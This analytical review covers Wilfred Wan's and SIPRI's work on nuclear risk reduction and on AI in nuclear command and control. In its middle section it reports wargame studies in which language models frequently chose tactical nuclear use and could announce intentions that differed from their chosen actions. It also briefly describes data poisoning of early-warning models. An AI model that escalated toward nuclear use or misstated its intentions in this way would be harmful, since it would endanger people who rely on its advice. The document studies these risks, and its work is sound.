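# Wilfred Wan on AI, emerging technologies and nuclear risk reduction

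## Wan's career and his 2019 account of how nuclear weapons might be used

Wilfred Wan is a political scientist who works on nuclear risk reduction, which covers measures meant to make the use of nuclear weapons less likely, whether or not the number of weapons falls. Since 2022 he has directed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that publishes a yearly estimate of the world's nuclear arsenals. He previously worked at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous UN body in Geneva funded by governments and foundations. Some of his later work concerns artificial intelligence in and around nuclear forces, and the risk that a conflict involving drones, cyberattacks or attacks on satellites could turn nuclear. It builds on a more general question he took up at UNIDIR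 in 2019, which was how a nuclear weapon could come to go off.

Wan holds a doctorate from the University of California, Irvine. According to SIPRI's biography *Dr Wilfred Wan*, he worked at Harvard's Belfer Center, at UNIDIR and, in Tokyo, at Hitotsubashi University and the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research. His book *Regional Pathways to Nuclear Nonproliferation* (University of Georgia Press, 2018) argues that more local and specialized arrangements could deal with the spread of nuclear weapons better than the existing global regime does. He applied this idea to Northeast Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. He continued to favor regional approaches, and both of his 2019 reports end with them.

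Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that the attacker could not accept. The threat is weak if a first attack would destroy the weapons needed to carry it out, so nuclear-armed states value a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Strategic stability is the condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces. All three depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders.

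The main legal instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which its parties review at periodic conferences. It recognizes five nuclear weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and bars its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have them. SIPRI estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the nine states together had 12,187 warheads as of January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

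### From a list of proposals to four pathways

Wan began by collecting proposals from academics, think tanks and governments. *Nuclear Risk Reduction: The State of Ideas* (Wan, 2019) condenses them into a one-page table, prepared for a side event at an NPT preparatory meeting. The table lists 22 kinds of activity under four headings (doctrine, strategy, operations and transparency), ranging from pledges never to use nuclear weapons first to physical barriers on missile silos.

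The table listed proposals but did not show which danger each would reduce. Wan recognized this problem. Even a seemingly technical fix, such as a switch that delays a missile launch, would require a government to consider its strategy and doctrine. He suggested judging proposals by their function, such as whether they give leaders more time to decide or make a state's intentions clearer. He then went further, proposing to reorganize the whole subject around the paths that lead to nuclear use.

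In his June 2019 paper *Nuclear Risk Reduction: A Framework for Analysis*, Wan starts from a nuclear detonation and works back to its causes. Analysts had usually divided nuclear use into deliberate and inadvertent. Wan objects that a leader who orders a strike in response to a false alarm fits neither category, because the order is deliberate but based on a mistake. He proposes four pathways instead. Doctrinal use follows declared policy, including its ambiguities. Escalatory use grows out of a tension or conflict. Unauthorized use happens without the approval of anyone in authority, whether by a rogue officer or a terrorist group. Accidental use comes from technical or human error.

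To each pathway he attaches objectives, and to each objective a handful of measures, nearly all of which other people had already proposed:

| Pathway | Objectives | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | Stigmatize use; narrow the conditions for it; clarify doctrine | No-first-use pledges; "sole purpose" declarations; talks on thresholds for use |
| Escalatory | Increase predictability; strengthen restraint; prevent crises | A common vocabulary for deterrence; lower readiness; hotlines; advance notice of missile tests |
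| Unauthorized | Better safeguarding; better risk assessment | A global system for securing weapons-usable material; independent domestic oversight; shared intelligence on incidents |
| Accidental | Stronger safety features; more operator control; containment of errors | Coded locks on weapons; backup systems; joint monitoring of launches; training |

Wan sees doctrinal risk in the discretion governments leave themselves over when to use nuclear weapons. Most nuclear-armed states have said when they would use them, usually in retaliation. But Russia's 2014 military doctrine, then in force, also allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that endangered the existence of the state. The United States' 2018 Nuclear Posture Review gave nuclear weapons a role against "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" and elsewhere counted cyber aggression among non-nuclear strategic threats.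 Some readers concluded that a cyberattack on American command and control might be enough to justify a nuclear response. On that reading, a president who believed such an attack was the start of a larger one could order a nuclear strike without departing from stated policy.

Wan wants states to reduce the number of such circumstances and define them more precisely. They could rule out nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, or declare that the sole purpose of their nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Military planners often prefer ambiguity because they think an adversary who is unsure what would trigger a nuclear response will be more cautious. Wan answers that this depends on restraint by both sides, which is less reliable when many players understand deterrence differently, and even less so in a crisis.

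Wan's example of escalatory use is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The US Navy was dropping depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface, but not all the crews recognized these as signals. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. One captain ordered his nuclear torpedo readied for battle. By some accounts he could not reach the General Staff in Moscow, and he held back only after consulting the officers on board.

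The newer drivers on Wan's list are mostly technical. One is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional systems are mixed so that an attack on one can harm or appear to threaten the other. For example, some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and a state that loses one in a conventional war may conclude that an adversary is blinding it ahead of a nuclear strike. Hypersonic glide vehicles create similar doubt, because the defender may not know until the last moment what they are aimed at or whether the warhead is nuclear. These risks are the reason for measures that keep nuclear and conventional systems apart, such as an agreement not to target NC3 in cyber operations, and for measures that give states more time to decide, such as hotlines.

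Wan's main example of the risk of unauthorized use is the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991. For about 72 hours the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from the outside world, including from the officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase. Loyal officials reportedly disabled it. Two more briefcases, held by the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, apparently stopped working too. Wan also covers terrorism at some length, though there is more evidence of ambition than of capacity. The Islamic State acquired some 40 kg of low-enriched uranium from scientific institutions in Iraq, but this is far from a bomb, and Wan notes that experts think a device that only scatters radioactive material is more plausible.

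The remedy here is to deny access, but this is difficult because outsiders know so little. Roughly 83 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium was in non-civilian custody when Wan wrote, and the public record on how states guard their warheads is patchy. Wan concedes that states have real security reasons not to reveal their weaknesses, so he recommends only modest steps, such as accident notification and regular exchanges among the nuclear-armed states.

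The best-known near miss, in 1983, falls under the accidental pathway. The Soviet early-warning system reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile, and within seconds four more. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov had no time to check the system, so he relied on instinct and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused a satellite's false reading. Wan's measures against a repeat include coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorization, and the American practice of confirming an attack with two independent sensors of different types, such as an infrared satellite and a ground radar. Other measures have not been put into practice. The United States and Russia agreed in 1998 to set up a joint centre for sharing data on missile launches and in 2000 signed a memorandum on how it would work, but they had still not opened it when Wan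 wrote.

### What the scheme can and cannot settle

Petrov's case also shows how the categories overlap. If he had passed the warning up and the Soviet leadership had fired, the order would have been deliberate, and the leadership would have seen it as ordinary retaliation. Wan classes false alarms as accidents because an error sets them off, but he also writes that tampering with early-warning data could lead to doctrinal or escalatory use on false premises. The same sort of event can therefore fall into different categories, depending on which step in the sequence one looks at. Wan acknowledges that the categorization is not "hard and fast", and the overlap matters little in practice, since one can work on the sensor and on the policy of quick retaliation at the same time.

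Wan also describes how one pathway can make another more likely. Vague doctrine raises the risk of escalation. Russian talk of limited nuclear strikes led many in the West to believe that Moscow had a policy of "escalate to de-escalate", which Moscow denied, and that belief could make a large Russian exercise look more threatening than it was. Secrecy about stockpiles raises the risk of both theft and accidents. Crises have the widest effect. In 1962 President Kennedy promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere, which widened the scope for doctrinal use. Higher alert levels created more ways for warning and response systems to fail. Historians still dispute whether the submarine captain needed an order from Moscow to fire, so firing his torpedo might have counted as unauthorized use as well as escalation.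 If crises can open all four pathways, preventing them looks like the most worthwhile measure on the list, though Wan does not draw that conclusion.

Wan's scheme has no probabilities in it. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2020), a paper on NATO for the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome, he explains that risk is a function of probability and consequence, and that there are serious barriers to calculating it for events so rare and so destructive. That is a fair reason not to invent numbers, but leaving them out weakens his claim, made in both 2019 reports, that narrowing particular pathways and reducing their number will reduce risk overall. This follows only if closing one path does not widen another. If, to use made-up figures, a measure cut the yearly chance of an accidental launch by one in ten thousand but raised the chance of a deliberate strike in a crisis by two in ten thousand,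 it would make the world more dangerous, and nobody could tell from the framework.

The framework report gives the example of "de-alerting" on its first page of text. De-alerting means lowering the readiness of nuclear forces through steps such as storing warheads apart from their missiles. Supporters argue that it makes inadvertent launch less likely, especially in a crisis. Opponents reply that it undermines deterrence and raises the risk of an adversary striking first, because a force that needs hours to reassemble is a tempting target. Wan calls de-alerting one of the most prominent ideas in the field. He lists it under escalatory risk and leaves the question of whether it damages deterrence to other studies.

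Almost everything Wan wrote about AI in 2019 is in a few sentences of the chapter on accidents. He reports a suggestion that machine learning could give commanders a better picture of events by taking over some of the searching and processing of data, but adds that new technical components make a system more complex and can hide weaknesses from its operators. He also mentions calls for commitments to keep people in the decisions that depend on early warning and NC3.

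By the time of the NATO paper, Wan was applying the same worry to deterrence policy. The United States had put a low-yield warhead on some of its submarine-launched missiles to strengthen regional deterrence, and the alliance had expanded its exercises near the Russian border. Advocates say such steps lower the risk of nuclear use. Wan warns that they may blur the line between conventional and nuclear war, or look aggressive to the other side. His concern also covers Russian conduct, including missile deployments in Kaliningrad.

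None of this makes the framework useless. Wan says that he will not weigh individual measures or their unintended consequences, because that requires looking at a particular region and its rivals. As a checklist it is good: it makes the advocate of any measure say which detonation the measure is supposed to prevent, which the table in *The State of Ideas* did not. It offers no evidence that a given measure works. (The appendix to the framework, oddly, still sorts its proposals by type of measure, so a reader has to do the matching by hand.)

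### The quarrel with disarmament

Supporters of nuclear abolition object instead that if governments can show their arsenals are safe and well guarded, they come under less pressure to give them up, and the arsenals begin to look like something a responsible state may keep. Wan states this objection in his closing pages, as the view that risk reduction is a "status quo endeavour". He also gives evidence for it, noting that nuclear-armed states often cite better safety, security and reliability when they describe their modernization programmes.

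In his 2019 reply, Wan does not accept that modernization is simply risk reduction, because a programme that makes accidents less likely may also produce weapons that commanders find easier to use. He also holds that risk reduction "stands on its own" as a way to create better conditions for talks on all nuclear issues, including disarmament. In the 2020 paper he moves closer to the critics, writing that risk reduction is "not a substitute for nuclear disarmament" and that the ultimate step in reducing the risk is to eliminate the weapons, since the risk lasts as long as they do. He asks whether NATO should consolidate or withdraw the American tactical weapons in Europe, and whether its nuclear sharing harms the norms of non-proliferation and disarmament.

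Wan also faces critics from the opposite side. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais has called the idea of a permanently high risk of nuclear use a "myth", given that no state has used the weapons since 1945. Wan accepts that responsible management, rather than luck, may explain this record, but argues that the management will have to change as the technology does.

The first half of his reply to the abolitionists seems right. Their objection is stronger against the accidental pathway and parts of the unauthorized one, where a government can most easily take credit for safety while giving up nothing, because coded locks and fire-resistant warheads leave the arsenal and its purpose unchanged. It is weaker against measures such as a no-first-use pledge or the withdrawal of battlefield weapons, which reduce the role of nuclear arms and are close to what disarmament advocates ask for anyway.

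The claim that risk reduction helps disarmament is harder to support, though Wan's history is consistent with it. The superpowers signed an agreement on preventing accidental war in 1971 and concluded their first round of strategic arms talks a year later. After the Cold War, NATO called its nuclear forces "weapons of last resort", scrapped its ground-launched nuclear systems and took nuclear weapons off its surface ships. But in both cases relations between the rivals were already improving, which could by itself explain both the safety measures and the cuts. The trend since then has also been discouraging. In SIPRI's June 2026 statement, Hans Kristensen, an associate senior fellow there, said that nuclear weapon states were "sidelining, and even walking away from" their disarmament commitments. That does not prove the abolitionists right, since risk reduction has also made little progress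 in those years. Neither side has an example of a state that kept its arsenal, or gave it up, because it had made it safer.

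## AI in nuclear decision-making, 2022 to 2025

Wan's 2019 framework covered AI in a few sentences. At SIPRI, the subject became a separate project with funding from the German foreign ministry, and some of the work is by Wan's colleagues. Vladislav Chernavskikh, a research assistant in the programme Wan directs, was the sole author of *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI, 2024), a survey of what is technically possible. He then wrote *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, June 2025) with Jules Palayer of SIPRI's AI governance programme.

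Wan co-authored two other papers in 2025, both with Fei Su, a SIPRI researcher on East Asian security, as first author. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, March 2025) reviewed what governments had already agreed. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, October 2025) set out the risks and a longer list of remedies.

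Soviet and American command systems already used rule-based AI during the Cold War, as Chernavskikh explained. Such a program follows rules that its developers wrote, for example to recognize a missile launch in sensor data and pass the finding to a human operator. Machine learning finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, which makes it more flexible and harder to predict. Chernavskikh doubted that machine learning would spread quickly through nuclear forces, because its output is unreliable, good data is scarce and old military equipment is hard to adapt. He also cited experts who think states will keep to rule-based systems for nuclear tasks.

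### False alarms and the people who check them

The October report begins with AI inside NC3, where it could help with early warning, targeting and decision support (sorting intelligence and suggesting options). Faster processing might give leaders more time to respond, but AI might also report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Su and colleagues point out that the fear of missing an attack can lead a state to automate more.

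Their example of a false positive is the 1983 alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged to be false. It came from Oko, a partly automated Soviet satellite system that they describe as immature or poorly tested. But even a much better system would give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a country comes under nuclear attack once in a hundred years. Its warning system makes one assessment a day, detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over the century's 36,500 days, it will raise about 37 false alarms and probably one true one, so about 97 per cent of its alarms will be false. Detecting every real attack would hardly change that figure. If false alarms were ten times rarer, nearly four in five alarms would still be false.

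A second sensor helps far more, provided that its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, both would raise a false alarm together on only one day in a million, and a joint alarm would be real about 96 times in 100. The American two-sensor rule that Wan described in 2019 relies on this independence. AI could weaken the rule if a single model merged the data from both sensors before anyone saw them, since one mistake could then corrupt both readings. An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis, because an attack is more likely then, but a false alarm also does the most harm during a crisis.

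Analysts who expect AI to improve early warning therefore have a good point, because a system that raised fewer false alarms would put fewer officers in Petrov's position. But it is hard to know whether a system would raise fewer false alarms, and how officers should treat the alarms it still raises.

Large models have billions of parameters, and Chernavskikh notes that the more parameters a model has, the harder it is to trace how an input led to an output. An adversary can exploit this opacity by corrupting a model's training data (data poisoning) or by feeding it false data while it is running. Defences against these attacks often make a model worse at detecting new kinds of threat.

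The operator may not catch the error either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and Su and colleagues worry that operators will mistake an algorithm's suggestion for their own judgement. According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, understanding the system does not fully prevent this, because an officer may have too little time or too much data to check its output. The March paper also mentions the opposite error, in which operators distrust a system that is right. Training operators to be more sceptical could make that error more common.

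Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a machine's warning, but it is only one case, and people remember it because he was right. An officer who instinctively dismissed a warning of a real attack would have shown the same independence. The case is better evidence for allowing time to check an alarm than for trusting human intuition over machines.

### Language models in simulated crises

Another problem for decision support is that there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. Su and colleagues write that this shortage "compels reliance on large language models", the kind of AI behind chatbots. That is an odd step, since a language model has no more real crises to learn from than any other system, only more writing about them. Even so, according to Chernavskikh, by 2024 branches of the US military were testing such models for summarizing text and for wargaming, and China was reportedly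 using Baidu's Ernie Bot in combat simulations.

The October report cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues as evidence that language models might encourage escalation. In the study, models played invented countries in a war game. Most of them escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe this study as a comparison with human players, apparently by mistake. Kenneth Payne of King's College London attributes that comparison to a different 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, of a crisis between the United States and China.

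Payne (2026) later ran a more elaborate simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash leading rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

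Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate.

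A larger test found, by contrast, that models rarely chose nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country that the model advised and the framing of the question. They put every version to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

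Part of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from what was counted. Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn, independent of the other turns, would use nuclear weapons in a little over a quarter of 16-turn games, still far below what Payne found. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent that kept escalating, and a single question has no opponent. Both tests included GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap.

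For a government adviser, the inconsistency of the models' answers may matter more than the averages. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models advising North Korea chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers, compared with 10 per cent for those advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. They also have no human answers for comparison, so their data can't show whether a group of officials would answer more consistently.

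These results support the SIPRI authors' caution about using language models for advice. They are weaker evidence about a real crisis, where a model's answer would be one input among many and its readers could reject it.

### Finding and striking nuclear forces

AI could also endanger nuclear forces by helping adversaries find them. A second-strike capability depends largely on hiding submarines in deep water and keeping truck-mounted missiles on the move. Su and colleagues describe how AI could locate both by searching sonar, radar and satellite data. Australia, Britain and the United States have tested algorithms for tracking Chinese submarines with sonar data. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, argued for putting American missiles on road vehicles, partly because AI and better sensors threaten American submarines.

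A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may build more of them. It may also adopt launch on warning, which allows it to fire when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its leaders would then have minutes to decide whether an alarm was real, so better AI for hunting submarines in one country could make a false alarm in another more dangerous. Su and colleagues think this could happen, and cite claims that China and India are moving towards launch on warning. They concede that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these changes.

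Other analysts expect deterrence to survive. Chernavskikh and Palayer, citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, write that the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states will probably remain safe in the near term. An attacker must find submarines, silos and airbases and then destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. Chernavskikh and Palayer are more worried about small arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. Their argument seems a fair reply for the United States and Russia, but it is less reassuring about how states will behave, because a government may change its posture out of an exaggerated fear.

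The remaining risk in the October report comes from non-nuclear weapons that AI makes more effective. AI could help hackers get into NC3 before a launch, or improve attacks on early-warning satellites. States without nuclear weapons can also use these tools. Ukraine's AI-guided drones have damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers, and Su and colleagues suggest that Japan may look for ways to disrupt an adversary's nuclear command if it loses confidence in American protection. This risk has the clearest real examples of the three, though none has led to nuclear use.

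### What "human control" covers

Governments have mostly responded with promises to keep people in charge. The main statements before 2025 differ in what they cover:

| Statement | Who made it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the NPT review conference, July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
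| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | The same kinds of action, with a human "in the loop", for presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 states at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | The same as the 2022 working paper |
| Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

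Of the nuclear-armed states, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the REAIM blueprint. China attended the summit but did not endorse it. Its statement with President Biden two months later was narrower because it left out the word "informing". For example, the Biden–Xi wording allows a model to select which satellite data a president sees, as long as a person gives the order. Under the working paper, a person must also control that selection if it is critical to the decision, but the paper does not explain what that person has to do.

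"Human in the loop" usually means that a machine cannot act until a person approves, while "human on the loop" means that it acts unless a person stops it. Neither term specifies how much the person must know, or whether approving a machine's summary is enough. States also authorize nuclear use in different ways. In the United States, Russia and France, one leader decides, while China may require a collective decision, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer.

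UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons have gone into more detail. A 2024 UN report on states' views, which the October paper summarizes, lists abilities operators should have, such as limiting the targets and area of an attack, changing the mission, and switching the system off. Some of these would be hard to apply to a ballistic missile, which nobody can recall after launch. Even for conventional weapons, Russia rejects any discussion of degrees of human involvement, and Britain says involvement will vary with the context.

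It is unclear how many nuclear-armed states have accepted the principle. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine, all but Israel and North Korea, as having affirmed it "in some form". Ten months earlier, Su and colleagues wrote that Russia and India had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. They quoted the head of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which is a judgement about the technology at the time rather than a promise.

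Some critics reject the principle of human control itself. The United States put the human control language into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it before opening the text to other states that November. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the language in closed meetings, saying that a focus on human control might legitimize human decisions to use nuclear weapons. This resembles the abolitionist objection to risk reduction in general. It has some force, because a pledge that people will decide on nuclear war implies that they may decide to fight one, but it does not justify letting a machine decide in the meantime.

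Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, by contrast, argue in a 2024 article cited in the October report that commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules back them up. Su and colleagues largely agree, concluding that such a commitment may not be a meaningful safeguard without working definitions, technical benchmarks and someone to hold accountable.

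### The authors' proposals

In March, Su and colleagues proposed rules on two levels. All nine nuclear-armed states would commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems in which advanced AI worries them most and set limits for each. They would not have to agree on a definition of AI, which changes too fast for a treaty to keep up with.

Testing is the most practical part of the plan. Friendly states would first set national standards for evaluating AI that affects nuclear decisions, including "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They could later exchange results. The October report adds that regulators could set stricter requirements for AI in nuclear systems than for AI elsewhere, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk civilian uses, and could require a way to shut a system down. These steps are easier to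 start because they need no agreement with an adversary, but they would do little to reassure an adversary.

The boldest proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Su and colleagues believe none is in operation yet, though Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly steer itself. They suggest the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not evade it by relabelling nuclear platforms as conventional. That would make the ban much harder to negotiate. The new American B-21 bomber, for instance, can carry nuclear weapons and is intended to fly with or without a crew.

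Checking compliance would be harder still because, according to the March paper, AI often leaves no visible trace on a weapon, and the access inspectors would need is "practically impossible" in nuclear forces. A ban would therefore rest largely on trust. It could still be worthwhile because it would give governments a reason to refuse such weapons before their armed forces come to depend on them.

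The authors also want better hotlines, including direct lines for incidents that involve AI, which they think could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. A hotline could help leaders explain a stray drone or a faked video, though it would have helped little in the few minutes Petrov had. It works only if the caller knows what went wrong, and even the owner of an opaque system may not know that.

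### The UN vote of December 2025

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) followed two months after the October report. It demands that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution does not bind states.

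The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of those six had written the 2022 working paper, and the resolution takes note of the French and British policy on human control. They may still have objected because the resolution applies to whole command systems rather than to critical actions, includes a request that governments publish how they will carry out their policies, and describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use.

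Washington and Moscow also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported in November 2025. The resolution passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, and the Assembly placed the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. The October report had recommended using REAIM and the UN to turn broad agreement on human control into working rules. REAIM offered no quick alternative to the UN, because its organizers postponed the third summit, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook. The vote suggests that the agreement was weaker than it appeared, at least once other states began to ask how the nuclear powers would put it into practice.

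## Escalation across domains and the NPT in 2026

The UN resolution dealt with AI in NC3, as most diplomacy on the subject does. Wan thinks this focus is too narrow. In a chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), he agrees that AI in NC3 matters but finds it "arguably more concerning" that conventional and nuclear missions are becoming entangled in many other ways. Current practice partly supports his view. Kristensen and Korda write in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that AI already contributes to many NC3 systems, but they assume it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Drones, cyberattacks and faked videos, by contrast, have already played a part in wars involving nuclear-armed states.

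Wan develops the point in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026), a SIPRI policy paper from January 2026. The same foundation supported the paper. Multidomain operations combine land, sea and air warfare with cyber operations, space operations or the spread of information.

Wan starts from the entanglement he described in 2019. Cyber operations, attacks on satellites and precise conventional missiles have made it worse, so a government under attack more often has to guess whether its nuclear forces were the target. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which Wan cites, described a cold war version of the problem, in which a conventional campaign convinces a state that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

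Guessing how another state will interpret an act is harder in cyberspace and outer space because states have little experience there and no shared thresholds. If one state manoeuvres close to another's satellite without notice, the two may disagree completely about how hostile the act was. States also don't agree on when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force. A government might ignore a dozen small intrusions, then treat the next one as an attack because of their combined effect.

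Some states have widened the circumstances in which they would consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 policy covers aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed one. North Korea's 2022 law allows pre-emptive use, including against a non-nuclear state acting "in collusion" with a nuclear-armed one. Other doctrines have become broader without any change of wording. For example, American nuclear forces exist to deter "all forms of strategic attack", a category that now includes more kinds of attack.

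Wan concludes that misjudgement is becoming more likely, especially because governments assume they can control escalation. His premise that newer weapons can reach nuclear forces is well supported, but how much they raise the chance of nuclear use depends on how leaders react. Wan gives no more of an estimate of this than he did in 2019, so his recent cases are the best available test of his argument.

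### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider Web, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with 117 drones that it had hidden on cargo trucks and launched remotely. According to Wan, the drones had been trained with AI and cost at most a few thousand dollars each. Ukraine was targeting the long-range aircraft that fire cruise missiles at it. Some of these aircraft can also carry nuclear weapons. Wan writes that 10 to 13 of the strategic bombers disabled were nuclear-capable, and that the attack "effectively undermined" Russia's nuclear forces.

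His source for that number is an article that Pravda.ru, a Russian news site, published the day after the attack. In his chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation, he gives a much higher figure of over 40 damaged strategic bombers. The Security Service of Ukraine claims a similar number in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, with 41 aircraft hit, but its count includes A-50 radar planes, which are not bombers.

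Other early estimates of the aircraft destroyed were lower. A NATO official put the number at 10 to 13, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). American officials told Reuters it was about 10, in a report the South China Morning Post ran as *Ukraine damaged fewer Russian warplanes in drone attack than claimed*. Satellite images confirmed 15, according to The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*.

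The most useful count for nuclear purposes came a year later in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), which identified seven destroyed Tu-95 heavy bombers in satellite images and cited a report of damage to an eighth. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* reported no visual evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other heavy bomber. Ukraine also destroyed some smaller Tu-22 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons too. Wan's figure of 10 to 13 is therefore plausible if it covers all nuclear-capable aircraft, but too high for the heavy bombers in Russia's strategic forces.

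Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 60 heavy bombers left, so it lost roughly a tenth of its fleet. They also estimate that it has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, almost nine in ten of them on land-based and submarine missiles. "Effectively undermined" is too strong, because the drones did not hit those missiles and Russia could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack.

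The smaller number does not seriously weaken Wan's argument, because the danger he describes depends on what Moscow thought the attack was for. Russia could have concluded that the West had helped, or that Ukraine was trying to weaken Russia's nuclear forces. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but officials did neither. Ukraine reportedly did not tell Washington in advance, so the United States could truthfully deny involvement. But the lack of warning also meant that a state without nuclear weapons could create a crisis between two nuclear powers on its own.

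Russian policy allows for nuclear use after an attack on military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Moscow could have argued that Spider Web was such an attack, but instead it moved its bombers, and most of the Tu-95s are now at Ukrainka in the Russian Far East. Doctrine is evidently a poor guide to what a government will do, and Kristensen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the policy's 2024 revision changed Russia's actual plans.

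### South Asia and the Viasat attack

In April 2025 terrorists killed civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India responded in May by striking what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan, and several days of fighting followed. AI-generated material spread false stories of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets, and mainstream broadcasters in both countries repeated them. India's chief of defence staff said that countering fake news had taken up 15 per cent of the military's time. Wan believes that such material could easily have prolonged the conflict, which might have led to a nuclear confrontation.

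That may be so, but he offers no evidence that a fake misled a commander in either country. Disinformation could also act more slowly, through public opinion. In his Global Challenges Foundation chapter, he quotes analysts who see disinformation as a way to push governments into more belligerent positions.

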